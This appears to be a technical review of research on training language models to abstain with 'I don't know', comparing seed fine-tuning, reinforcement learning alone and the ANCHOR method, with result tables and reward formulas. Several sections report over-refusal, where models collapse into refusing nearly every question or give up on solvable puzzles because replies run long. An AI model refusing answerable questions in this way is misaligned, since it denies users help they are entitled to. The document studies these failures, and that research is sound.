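At a starting rate of 6.6%, about 42% of Granite's groups would contain an abstention, so rarity was no obstacle. Yet with an abstention reward of −0.25, the value used on MATH, reinforcement learning alone barely changed how often Granite abstained. With a reward of 0, the rate rose to 78%. The threshold formula predicts a change between these two rewards because Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered, above the 37.5% threshold at −0.25 and just below the 50% threshold at 0. Reinforcement learning alone still needs to be tested on MATH with an abstention reward of 0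 or more. If Granite still never abstained there, rarity would be a much more convincing explanation.

The medical results also cast doubt on whether random labels taught Granite which questions to abstain on. At an abstention reward of −0.25, they tripled its abstention rate compared with reinforcement learning alone, but its accuracy when answering stayed about the same. Jha and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 after random labels, which gave abstention rates of 13%, 38% and 42%. Across all six rewards, accuracy when answering ranged from 34% to 49%, so abstaining more barely improved Granite's accuracy. The unseeded models were more selective, with accuracy when answering rising to 71% for Granite at a reward of 0 and 82% for Qwen at 0.3, though these figures rest on only about 20 and 60 answered questions.

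After fine-tuning with wrong-answer labels, Granite abstained on 4–8% of the medical questions at every reward tested. This fits poorly with the idea that too many abstentions in the seed examples leave a model stuck abstaining.

Only one comparison on MATH uses the same abstention reward with and without seeding. At a reward of −0.25, Granite abstained on 81% of problems when it was seeded with wrong-answer labels before reinforcement learning, and on none after reinforcement learning alone. This is the strongest evidence in the study that seeding changes the outcome of reinforcement learning. But seeding may have worked partly by making the model worse at maths. When the abstention reward was −0.95, the seeded model answered nearly every problem and was right only 27% of the time. At that accuracy, abstaining for −0.25 gives a higher average reward than answering, which was not true for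 the unseeded model.

The measurements are also rough. Jha and colleagues describe a test set of around 100 questions, on which a single abstention would count as 1%, so the starting rate of 0.03% must come from a much larger sample. If the unseeded model was tested on about 100 problems and never abstained, its true abstention rate could still be as high as 3%. The 5-point gap in abstention between the two kinds of labels could easily be chance, but the loss of more than 30 points in correct answers is too large to be chance.

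Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without seeding on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and varied the penalty for wrong answers. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of test problems, a rate between Granite's two. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. The model was right on about 70% of the training problems it answered, so abstaining would earn more reward on average than answering once $\lambda$ passed a threshold $\lambda^*$ of about 2.34. With penalties of $0.25\lambda^*$ and $0.8\lambda^*$, the model finished at 1–3% abstention. At $4\lambda^*$, it abstained on at least 99% of the test problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. No one would want a model that had collapsed in this way, but the result shows that reinforcement learning alone can amplify abstention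 from 2%.

The simple threshold doesn't fully explain a run at $1.25\lambda^*$, where the model still answered 94% of problems because its accuracy improved during training. Eventually, answering again had a higher expected reward than abstaining. Granite's accuracy on MATH also rose during reinforcement learning alone, which would have made abstaining less worthwhile as training went on.

At a starting abstention rate of 2%, the reward decided the outcome. These runs don't show what happens at 0.03%, where abstentions are more than 60 times rarer. The sampling argument is still sound at that rate, but the MATH result doesn't isolate the effect of rare sampling.

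### Refusing a forgotten topic

A cleaner test of seeding comes from research on unlearning, which aims to stop a model from revealing what it knows about a chosen topic. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*RULE*, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about a target such as Stephen King while still answering similar questions about others, such as J.K. Rowling. They argue that models "rarely generate refusals spontaneously", so they first fine-tuned the model on refusals about the target. They then used GRPO, rewarding the model for refusing questions about the target and answering the similar ones.

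The forget score below measures how much of the correct answer about the target still appears in the model's replies, so lower is better. The retain score measures the same thing for neighbouring topics, so higher is better.

| Training | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RL alone | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| RL with an instruction to refuse | 44.2 | 65.5 |
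| Fine-tuning on refusals, then RL | 27.7 | 73.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone lowered the forget score by 5.5 points and fine-tuning alone by 19.8. Together they lowered it by 49.2, almost twice the sum of the separate effects. One would expect this if the fine-tuning examples made refusals common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them. The retain score was higher after reinforcement learning alone mostly because the model changed so little. Fine-tuning took about 2 minutes per target on four GPUs, compared with 28 minutes for reinforcement learning.

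One experiment suggests that fine-tuning is not the only way to make refusals common enough to be rewarded. Zhang, Jin and colleagues instructed the unseeded model to refuse questions about the target when sampling its first replies, then removed the instruction. This lowered the forget score about two-thirds as much as the full method did, but it hurt neighbouring topics more. They suspect that the refusals did not last because the model no longer had the instruction that had prompted them.

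They call their unseeded condition "cold start", the reverse of DeepSeek's usage, so the result is easy to misread.

The unseeded model learned slowly, but the reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, so a longer run might have succeeded. The reward may also have steered the unseeded model away from refusing, since half of it was for refusing and half for mentioning the target by name. A reply that named Stephen King and answered the question in full could earn half the reward, and GRPO would reinforce it over an answer that left out his name.

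Without examples, it is also unusually hard for a model to discover that it should refuse questions about a topic it is meant to forget. The model can still answer them, and nothing in a question about Stephen King shows that he is off limits. By contrast, the text of a maths problem with a missing number contains a reason to abstain, and Shi and colleagues succeeded in teaching abstention on such problems with reinforcement learning alone.

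## The case for reinforcement learning alone

Seed examples may be unnecessary even if reinforcement learning only strengthens replies the model already produces. A new method for solving olympiad problems may take hundreds of tokens, so a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. "I don't know" is only three words long and appears many times in any language model's training data. On this view, the model needs only an incentive to use the phrase on maths problems and trivia questions, which can come from a sentence in the prompt that permits abstaining and plenty of training questions on which abstaining earns a higher reward than answering.

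The prompt only has to produce the first few abstentions, and the reward can then shape when the model abstains. On problems the model can solve, reinforcement learning scores an abstention below the right answer, a contrast that fine-tuning on abstentions doesn't provide. It also scores the current model's replies, so it doesn't depend on labels from an earlier checkpoint. Seeding can also reduce accuracy. In Jha and colleagues' main comparison on MATH, the seeded versions of Granite solved 31 to 45 percentage points fewer problems than the unseeded one.

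### Mixing unanswerable problems into maths training

Shi and colleagues tested this approach with a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems with known answers, and had o3-mini rewrite problems so that they couldn't be answered. o3-mini could delete a condition, make a condition vague, remove the question, add an impossible condition (such as a machine that produces cans of soda every 0 minutes), or ask about a person the problem never mentions. It chose which method to use and could decline if no natural rewrite existed.

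The instructions also required o3-mini to try solving each rewrite, to change it again if it was still solvable, and to avoid words such as "unknown" and "missing". Without that last rule, a model in training could learn to abstain whenever such a word appeared. When GPT-4o did the same job, only 67% of its rewrites were sound, compared with 87% for o3-mini, mainly because many of GPT-4o's were still solvable or had obvious flaws.

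The researchers then trained four models for 200 steps on mixtures in which SUM problems replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the ordinary ones. Every prompt allowed the answer "I don't know", and the binary reward counted it as correct for unanswerable problems. None of the models was given a worked example of abstaining beforehand.

Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, does not need to compare several replies to the same question. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and a reply's advantage is roughly its actual reward minus the prediction. If the critic predicts a reward near 0 for an unanswerable problem, a single abstention that earns 1 has an advantage near 1. But the model still has to produce that abstention. Each step used 1,024 questions with one reply each, so if 10% of the questions were unanswerable, each step included about 102 of them. A model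 that abstained on 5% of those would earn about five rewards for abstaining per step. If 1% of the questions were unanswerable, it would earn about one every two steps.

Ordinary training, with no unanswerable problems, made the models worse at abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, a human-labelled dataset. Training with 10% SUM problems reversed this for three of the four models. The first figure in each table cell is from ordinary training, and the second is from training with 10% SUM problems. The SUM test set contains 246 rewritten problems that people had checked. The last column shows average accuracy over five sets of solvable maths problems.

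| Model | Refused, UMWP (%) | Refused, SelfAware (%) | Refused, SUM test (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The result for the 7-billion-parameter base model matters most here, because it learned to abstain without prior training to follow instructions or refuse politely. Instruction training did speed up learning. The two instruct models often levelled off within 50 steps, after about 5,000 replies to unanswerable problems when these made up 10% of the training problems. The base model took 100 to 150 steps, or 10,000 to 15,000 such replies.

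Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average. Most individual drops were 5 points or less, but the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The largest of these drops, 10 points, was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. False refusals are an unlikely cause, because that model had barely learned to refuse even unanswerable maths problems. Random variation between training runs could explain the drop, as could having fewer solvable problems to practise on.

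### When 10% is too few

When 10% of its training questions rewarded abstaining, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused about 15% of the time, averaged over the three unanswerable sets, which was no better than with a share of 0% or 1%. The average rose to about 90% with a 30% share and about 95% with a 50% share. Shi and colleagues changed nothing else between these runs, so the larger share was enough to teach the model to abstain without seeding. If they had stopped at 10%, the model would have looked like a clear case for seeding.

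More unanswerable problems could help in two ways. The simpler one is sampling: with three times as many such problems, the model produces about three times as many abstentions that earn a reward. The other is the balance of rewards for a model that can't yet tell the two kinds of problem apart. Suppose a share $s$ of the problems is unanswerable and the model solves a fraction $a$ of the rest. Always abstaining earns $s$ per question on average, and always answering earns $(1-s)a$. Abstaining is therefore the better blanket policy when

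$$a < \frac{s}{1-s}$$

When 10% of the problems are unsolvable, the model must solve fewer than 11% of the solvable ones for abstaining to earn more reward than answering. At 30% the limit is 43%, and at 50% abstaining earns more unless the model solves every solvable problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 49% on the five test sets, which include easy school problems, so it may well have solved fewer than 43% of the competition problems in its training data. At a 30% share, it could then have gained by first abstaining more on every kind of problem and later learning which ones to answer.

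The larger Qwen base model probably couldn't have learned that way at a 10% share, because blanket abstention would have lowered its reward. It must have started with some ability to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. The small model may have lacked that ability, or it may have abstained too rarely on maths. Unlike the larger model, it was also specialised in mathematics and limited to 3,000 tokens per reply instead of 8,000.

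Raising the share of unanswerable problems can lower accuracy on solvable ones. At 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for the 7B base model and from about 36% to 25% for Llama, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. Because SUM problems replaced solvable ones, the 50% runs also included half as much training on solvable problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did well at 30%, where its accuracy was still around 49%. That is a much better tradeoff than Granite's seed examples produced. The experiment shows that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't need a seed, but not that a seed would have been worse, because nobody tested the model with a seed and a 10% share.

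### Judgement or over-refusal

After training on maths alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, which are factual. Shi and colleagues take such results as evidence that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. But they used none of SelfAware's answerable questions, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. All five of their answerable test sets are mathematical, so they did not measure false refusals on factual questions.

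The two larger Qwen models also refused more often on SelfAware than on the SUM test problems, which closely resemble their training data. This could be because questions like the one about the location of all aliens are easy to recognise as unanswerable, or equally because the models had learned to abstain on anything that didn't look like a solvable maths problem. Testing the models on a few hundred ordinary factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, would distinguish between the two explanations.

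The evidence is better for maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still solved 85% of GSM8K's school problems, which it could not have done if it refused indiscriminately. Accuracy is an incomplete check, because it doesn't fall when a model abstains on a solvable problem it would have got wrong anyway. But those abstentions do little harm, and users may prefer them to wrong answers.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model refuse most questions in an unfamiliar domain, and reinforcement learning can avoid this. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, with "I don't know" as the target for those outside its knowledge. The original model had solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, but the fine-tuned model solved 2% and abstained on 91%. When they instead trained the original model by reinforcement learning on the same factual questions, it solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

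### Rewarding abstention on factual questions

That second model was trained with TruthRL, which needs no list of unanswerable questions. Wei and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no seed examples, and prompted the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

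The table shows how often each model abstained on CRAG, followed by its accuracy on the questions it answered. The last column shows results for the fine-tuning on "I don't know" targets described above, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Model and setting (%) | Before training | RL, binary reward | RL, ternary reward | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with web pages | 7.7 / 53 | 0.2 / 60 | 24.0 / 74 | 18.5 / 59 |
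| Llama, from memory | 15.4 / 47 | 0.0 / 43 | 45.0 / 70 | 34.7 / 40 |
| Qwen, with web pages | 12.6 / 56 | 1.0 / 54 | 32.3 / 74 | 16.6 / 58 |
| Qwen, from memory | 21.3 / 39 | 0.2 / 35 | 66.4 / 74 | 63.6 / 40 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention in all four settings, and the ternary reward at least doubled it. Since the starting model and the prompt were the same, the reward caused the difference. The models trained with the ternary reward were also selective about which questions they answered. When answering from memory, Qwen abstained about equally often after reinforcement learning as after fine-tuning, but it was right on 74% of the questions it answered after reinforcement learning and 40% after fine-tuning. This comparison shows how poorly imitation alone can teach a model which questions to skip, but it doesn't test seeding, because the fine-tuned model had no reinforcement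 learning afterwards.

The selectivity follows from the ternary reward. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's average reward is negative, which happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group with two correct answers, one abstention and five wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is about +0.44 and each correct answer's is about +1.60. Training then favours both over a wrong answer, and correct answers most. During training, the abstention rate rose in groups that contained no correct answer and fell in groups that contained at least one.

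Training reduced the share of correct answers where the models had the least knowledge. Answering from memory, Qwen got 31% of all the questions right before training and 25% afterwards. With web pages to read, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 49% to 57%, though it reached 60% with the binary reward.

Changing the reward for abstaining had a moderate effect. Llama with web pages abstained on 15% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24% with 0 and 34% with +0.5. Jha and colleagues' unseeded models stopped abstaining altogether at −0.5, but they were answering multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. CRAG questions mostly don't offer options, so a model that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to guess it.

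Wei and colleagues also tried labeling the questions beyond the model's knowledge before training and giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on them. With the binary reward, this raised Llama's abstention rate from 0.2% to about 11%. With the ternary reward, it barely changed the rate and slightly increased the number of wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned during training, a weakness that fixed seed labels would share.

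Reinforcement learning alone can still fail badly if the scoring is poor. When the researchers replaced the judging model with simple matching rules, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such rules can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. If that happens often enough, answering almost never earns a reward, and the model scores better by abstaining on everything. Seed examples would not fix such a reward.

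### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call their version of the ternary reward Reinforced Hesitation. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, a wrong answer receives a reward of $-\lambda$ and an abstention receives 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces a larger update.

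The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and puzzles in which the model must work out which of five to seven people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The model had seen no examples of abstaining, but its prompt included a firm instruction to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. With no penalty, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, leaving about 3% for all other outcomes. It abstained on roughly 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

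The run with $\lambda = 10$ shows that over-abstention need not be permanent. Around step 80, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, that rate had fallen to about 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Even at 97% abstention, about one in five groups of eight responses still contains an attempt at an answer, and on easy puzzles many of those attempts would be right and earn a high advantage. At $\lambda = 20$, the model collapsed into abstaining on everything.

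Some of these abstentions were probably due more to the length limit than to doubt. Replies could be no longer than 4,096 tokens, and before training about 90% of attempts at hard puzzles ran over. The penalty for an unfinished reply was one and a half times that for a wrong answer, and abstaining had no penalty, so the model had an incentive to give up early. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the model gave reasons such as "this is taking too long". Giving up for such reasons is sensible under a fixed limit, but it is different from recognising that a question has no answer, and every question in these experiments has an answer.

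The other two experiments used medical exam questions from MedMCQA, again with Qwen3-1.7B, and the harder problems in MATH, with Qwen3.5-4B. Before introducing the penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues gave each model 20 or 30 steps of reinforcement learning to teach it the answer format. This warm-up included no examples of abstaining, and its reward counted only correct answers as successes, so the models had no reason to abstain.

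| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer when $p$ exceeds | MATH: abstained / correct when answering (%) | MedMCQA: abstained / correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 / 88.6 | 0.0 / 50.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.1 / 93.3 | 46.2 / 59.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8.2 / 93.4 | 78.9 / 75.5 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 13.0 / 94.0 | 92.8 / 87.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 34.4 / 95.8 | 99.6 / – |

After the warm-up, the model abstained on about 6% of the medical questions, close to Granite's starting rate of 6.6% on the same dataset. A penalty of 1 raised this to 46% without seeding. At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on almost everything. This was a reasonable response to the reward, because answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 91% confidence, and none of the medical models was right that often, even on the questions it chose to answer.

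The MATH results help answer whether an unseeded model would abstain on MATH if the reward for abstaining were higher, which Jha and colleagues' experiments left open. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to an abstention reward of 0 on their scale. With that reward, Qwen3.5-4B learned to abstain on 6.1% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.3%, while its correct answers fell by less than a point. So a model can learn to abstain on competition problems without examples if the reward for abstaining is high enough. But Qwen3.5-4B is larger and much stronger than Granite, so this doesn't prove that Granite could have done the same from a starting rate of 0.03%.

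Mohamadi and colleagues also checked whether the models abstained on the right questions. They took the problems on which a penalised model abstained in at least half of 16 attempts, and measured the unpenalised model's accuracy on them. On MATH with $\lambda = 1$, the unpenalised model scored 34% on the 154 such problems, compared with 88.5% overall. Abstention was less selective on the medical questions, where the corresponding figures for $\lambda = 1$ were 38% and 50%, so the model abstained on many questions it had a fair chance of getting right.

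### How much the prompt contributes

In all these experiments, the training prompt allowed "I don't know", and in some it also stated the scoring rule. Such a prompt has little effect without matching training. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 5 in the warmed-up medical model's prompt, its abstention rate fell from 6.6% to 5.9% instead of rising. They also trained a single model on MATH with a penalty that varied from prompt to prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with a difference of 34 percentage points between the separately trained models.

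The prompt may still matter a great deal at the start of training, when abstentions in a few percent of replies can be enough for the reward to reinforce. Shi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Mohamadi and colleagues all kept permission to abstain in the prompt throughout training, so their results show that reinforcement learning can do without seed examples when the prompt invites abstention. Training without that invitation would be a harder test, especially for a base model.

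## The case for supplying correct examples throughout reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues propose adding a correct worked solution to every group throughout reinforcement learning. They argue that when a question is so hard that every reply in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO, even after fine-tuning. For hard questions, they therefore dispute an assumption shared by advocates of seeding and advocates of reinforcement learning alone, that the reward can take over once a model sometimes abstains.

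They tested the idea on two sets of puzzles. Half the puzzles in each set are unanswerable, and a program can write a correct solution to every one.

### The two sets of puzzles

GraphLA contains the restaurant-price puzzles mentioned earlier, in which each sentence is a linear equation. A very small puzzle of this kind might be:

- A crab cake costs 17 dollars.
- Three dumplings cost 4 dollars less than two crab cakes.
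- Two pizzas and one dumpling cost 50 dollars.
- How much does a pizza cost?

Two crab cakes cost 34 dollars, so three dumplings cost 30 and one costs 10. Two pizzas then cost 40 dollars, and one costs 20. Without the second sentence, the third still relates the price of pizzas to the price of dumplings, but neither price can be determined, so the right answer is "Unknown".

The training puzzles involve 15 dishes. In one published example, the solver starts from a crab cake at 17 dollars and has to work out nine more prices in turn, the last of which is the answer. Five of the example's fifteen sentences are irrelevant.

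Liu and colleagues took this design from *TreeCut* (2025), a dataset of maths problems in which researchers can choose how far the missing link is from the quantity the problem asks for. That distance affects how often models invent an answer and how hard the gap is to notice. In Liu and colleagues' published example of an unanswerable puzzle, the missing sentence is the only one that would have given a price outright, so a reader can see without doing any algebra that no price follows. If the missing link is in the middle of the chain, the reader has to trace the chain to find the break.

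GraphLI consists of logical implication puzzles. Suppose that if Clara went to the party, Olivia finished her essay, and that if Olivia finished her essay, Quinn went to rehearsal. If Clara went to the party, can we conclude that Quinn went to rehearsal? The answer is "Yes". Liu and colleagues make such a puzzle unanswerable by removing a premise, altering one (for example by negating it), or changing the conclusion so that it no longer follows. Without the premise that Clara went to the party, the right answer is "No".

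This "No" is a weaker form of abstention than "Unknown". It is one of only two permitted answers, so a model that guesses at random gives it half the time. "No" is also correct when the premises disprove the conclusion. For example, if the premises prove that Quinn went to rehearsal, the answer to "Can we conclude that Quinn stayed away?" is also "No".

A program writes the reference solutions by following every link in the puzzle, leaving the path to the question until last. The solution to an unanswerable puzzle therefore ends in "Unknown" or "No" only after a full search.

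### What each kind of training produced

Liu and colleagues used three Alibaba models: Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen-3-0.6B and Qwen-3-1.7B. Before training, all three scored close to zero on answerable GraphLA puzzles that needed more than six steps. The training puzzles needed 5 to 14 steps in GraphLA and 15 in GraphLI. The GraphLA prompt included an instruction to write "Unknown" if the price could not be determined.

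The supervised fine-tuning used the reference solutions, so about half of the seed examples contained an abstention. Curriculum learning used no seed examples and trained the model with GRPO twice, first on easier puzzles and then on the hard ones. ANCHOR is Liu and colleagues' own method. Each cell below gives the percentage of unanswerable puzzles the model got right, followed by the percentage of answerable ones.

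| GraphLA | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19 / 1 | 17 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 100 / 8 | 32 / 4 | 100 / 33 |
| GRPO alone | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 98 / 5 | 100 / 5 | 100 / 23 |
| Curriculum | 89 / 99 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 95 |
| ANCHOR | 92 / 39 | 98 / 23 | 99 / 99 |
| ANCHOR with curriculum | 100 / 98 | 97 / 29 | 100 / 99 |

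| GraphLI | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59 / 41 | 48 / 20 | 42 / 52 |
| Fine-tuning only | 46 / 61 | 54 / 47 | 50 / 47 |
| GRPO alone | 39 / 61 | 50 / 72 | 84 / 73 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0 / 100 | 60 / 56 | 63 / 66 |
| Curriculum | 83 / 95 | 86 / 88 | 99 / 83 |
| ANCHOR | 79 / 77 | 79 / 87 | 73 / 98 |
| ANCHOR with curriculum | 63 / 99 | 92 / 96 | 92 / 93 |

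On GraphLA, GRPO alone made all three models answer "Unknown" to everything. The reward explains this collapse. On an unanswerable puzzle, "Unknown" earns a reward and an invented price does not, so training favours "Unknown". On an answerable puzzle, the model almost never finds the right price, and a wrong price scores the same as a false refusal, so it has no incentive to return to answering. Always answering "Unknown" is right half the time, while the untrained models solved at most 1% of the answerable puzzles.

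Once the model always abstains, all responses in a group earn the same reward, so training can no longer correct the false refusals. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, a model recovered from abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles because its few attempts to answer were often right, but attempts on GraphLA were almost never right.

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model might seem to be a safeguard. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not be. They describe a model that decides whether to answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ is its value before training. The penalty pulls $v$ back with a force proportional to

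$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,(v-v_0)$$

The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The same product also scales the push from the reward, so both forces weaken as the model stops answering. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

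Their analysis also explains how abstention spreads from one kind of question to another. If each question had its own value of $v$, the model would learn to abstain only where abstaining earns more reward than answering. Real models share parameters across questions, so training a model to abstain on some questions makes it less likely to answer others. Their reward differs from Liu and colleagues' because it penalises wrong answers and gives zero for abstaining, but the spread from unanswerable to answerable puzzles is similar.

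### Why a seed may not last

Fine-tuning before GRPO did not prevent the collapse on GraphLA. Qwen-3-1.7B solved 33% of the answerable puzzles after fine-tuning alone, but 23% when GRPO followed. Qwen-2.5-3B went from 8% to 5%, a difference of 9 puzzles out of 297 that could be chance. Qwen-3-0.6B had learned little from fine-tuning, and after GRPO it abstained on nearly every puzzle.

In the same tables, all three seeded models still recognised at least 98% of the unanswerable puzzles after GRPO, but their ability to work out prices, which was weak to begin with, did not improve. If a fine-tuned model still gets most answerable puzzles wrong, GRPO has almost the same problem as it did without the seed.

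On GraphLI, the seeded Qwen-2.5-3B collapsed the opposite way, answering "Yes" to every puzzle. Seeding also seems to have held back Qwen-3-1.7B, which got 64% of all GraphLI puzzles right with seeding and 78% with GRPO alone. That gap is too large for the choice of 300 test puzzles to explain. Liu and colleagues report that extensively tuning the training settings did not fix the seeded runs.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that the Tülu models abstained on a smaller share of unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following. That training rewarded correct results, so it did little to reinforce abstention. Liu and colleagues did reward abstention, which probably explains why it survived in their seeded GraphLA runs. A seeded behaviour can therefore fade either because the reward doesn't support it or because the task is too hard for the reward to be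 of any use.

### How ANCHOR works

ANCHOR stands for "Augmented with Necessary Correct and HOnest Reasoning". For each question, training goes through the following steps:

1. The model samples five replies.
2. The program adds the reference solution as a sixth reply, as if the model had written it.
3. The program scores all six together, and GRPO then updates the model as usual.

If all five sampled replies are wrong and get a reward of 0, and the reference solution gets 1, the six rewards have a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. The reference solution then gets an advantage of about +2.24, and each wrong reply gets about −0.45.

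The method discourages both false refusals and invented answers. If the model abstains five times on an answerable puzzle, the reference solution gives the price, and the update makes those refusals less likely. If it invents five prices for an unanswerable puzzle, the reference solution ends in "Unknown". ANCHOR supplies these examples throughout training, but they influence the model only while it still makes mistakes, because every advantage is zero when all five answers are right.

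The reference solution $y^*$ adds the following term to the GRPO gradient:

$$\frac{\hat A^*}{G\,|y^*|}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\hat A^*$ is the advantage of the reference solution, $|y^*|$ is its length in tokens, and $G$ is the size of the group including it. The factor $\alpha_t$ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled the group:

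$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)}{\pi_{\text{old}}\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)}, \qquad \alpha_t = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if } w_t \le 1+\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling.

The added term differs from the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the same solution only through $\hat A^*$, $G$ and $\alpha_t$.

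Suppose the group contains only the reference solution, so that $G = 1$. At the first update, the model's probabilities have not yet changed, so every $\alpha_t$ is 1. If the advantage is also 1, the two gradients are identical. In later updates, they differ only through $\alpha_t$.

Liu and colleagues describe this as an exact reduction to supervised fine-tuning with clipping, but the reduction requires setting the advantage to a positive number by hand, because the usual formula gives 0/0 for a single reply.

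With a larger group, ANCHOR differs from fine-tuning because it adjusts each example's weight according to how well the model is doing and makes the model's own wrong replies less likely.

### Earlier attempts to mix examples into reinforcement learning

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan et al., 2025) had already used this approach to teach mathematical reasoning. Each group of eight replies contained seven from the model being trained and one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B earned almost no reward with reinforcement learning alone but improved steadily when the DeepSeek-R1 solutions were added.

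They also found that simply adding the solutions produced quick early gains, but the model's replies became less varied and its progress stalled. The model learned mostly from the parts of the solutions it already found likely, because their formula multiplied each token's contribution by the probability the model gave it. They corrected this by giving unlikely tokens more weight. *MOER* (2026), which builds on their method, also treats the loss of variety as a central problem.

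ANCHOR's $w_t$ starts at 1 for every token, however unlikely, so it avoids this particular cause. Loss of variety could still matter for abstention, because a model that stops varying between answering and abstaining gives GRPO less to compare.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim that mixing is better than seeding. It reports two bugs in widely used fine-tuning software. The more serious one discarded most of the training signal in each batch when the software used CPU memory to save GPU memory. Because of these bugs, several studies had compared their mixed methods with badly fine-tuned models.

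With the bugs fixed, fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method and 50.1% for Yan and colleagues' method. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method. Limozin and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model succeeds when reinforcement learning begins. After fine-tuning, Llama already earned about 60% of the available reward on the training problems, while the mixed methods started near zero and had to learn the basics from one example per group.

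The more serious bug probably did not affect Liu and colleagues, who used a different system for distributing the training across processors. The software they used for GRPO had the other bug, which gave some examples too much weight, until November 2025. This bug could have affected their fine-tuning if they used the same software for it, but its effect in Limozin and colleagues' tests was small.

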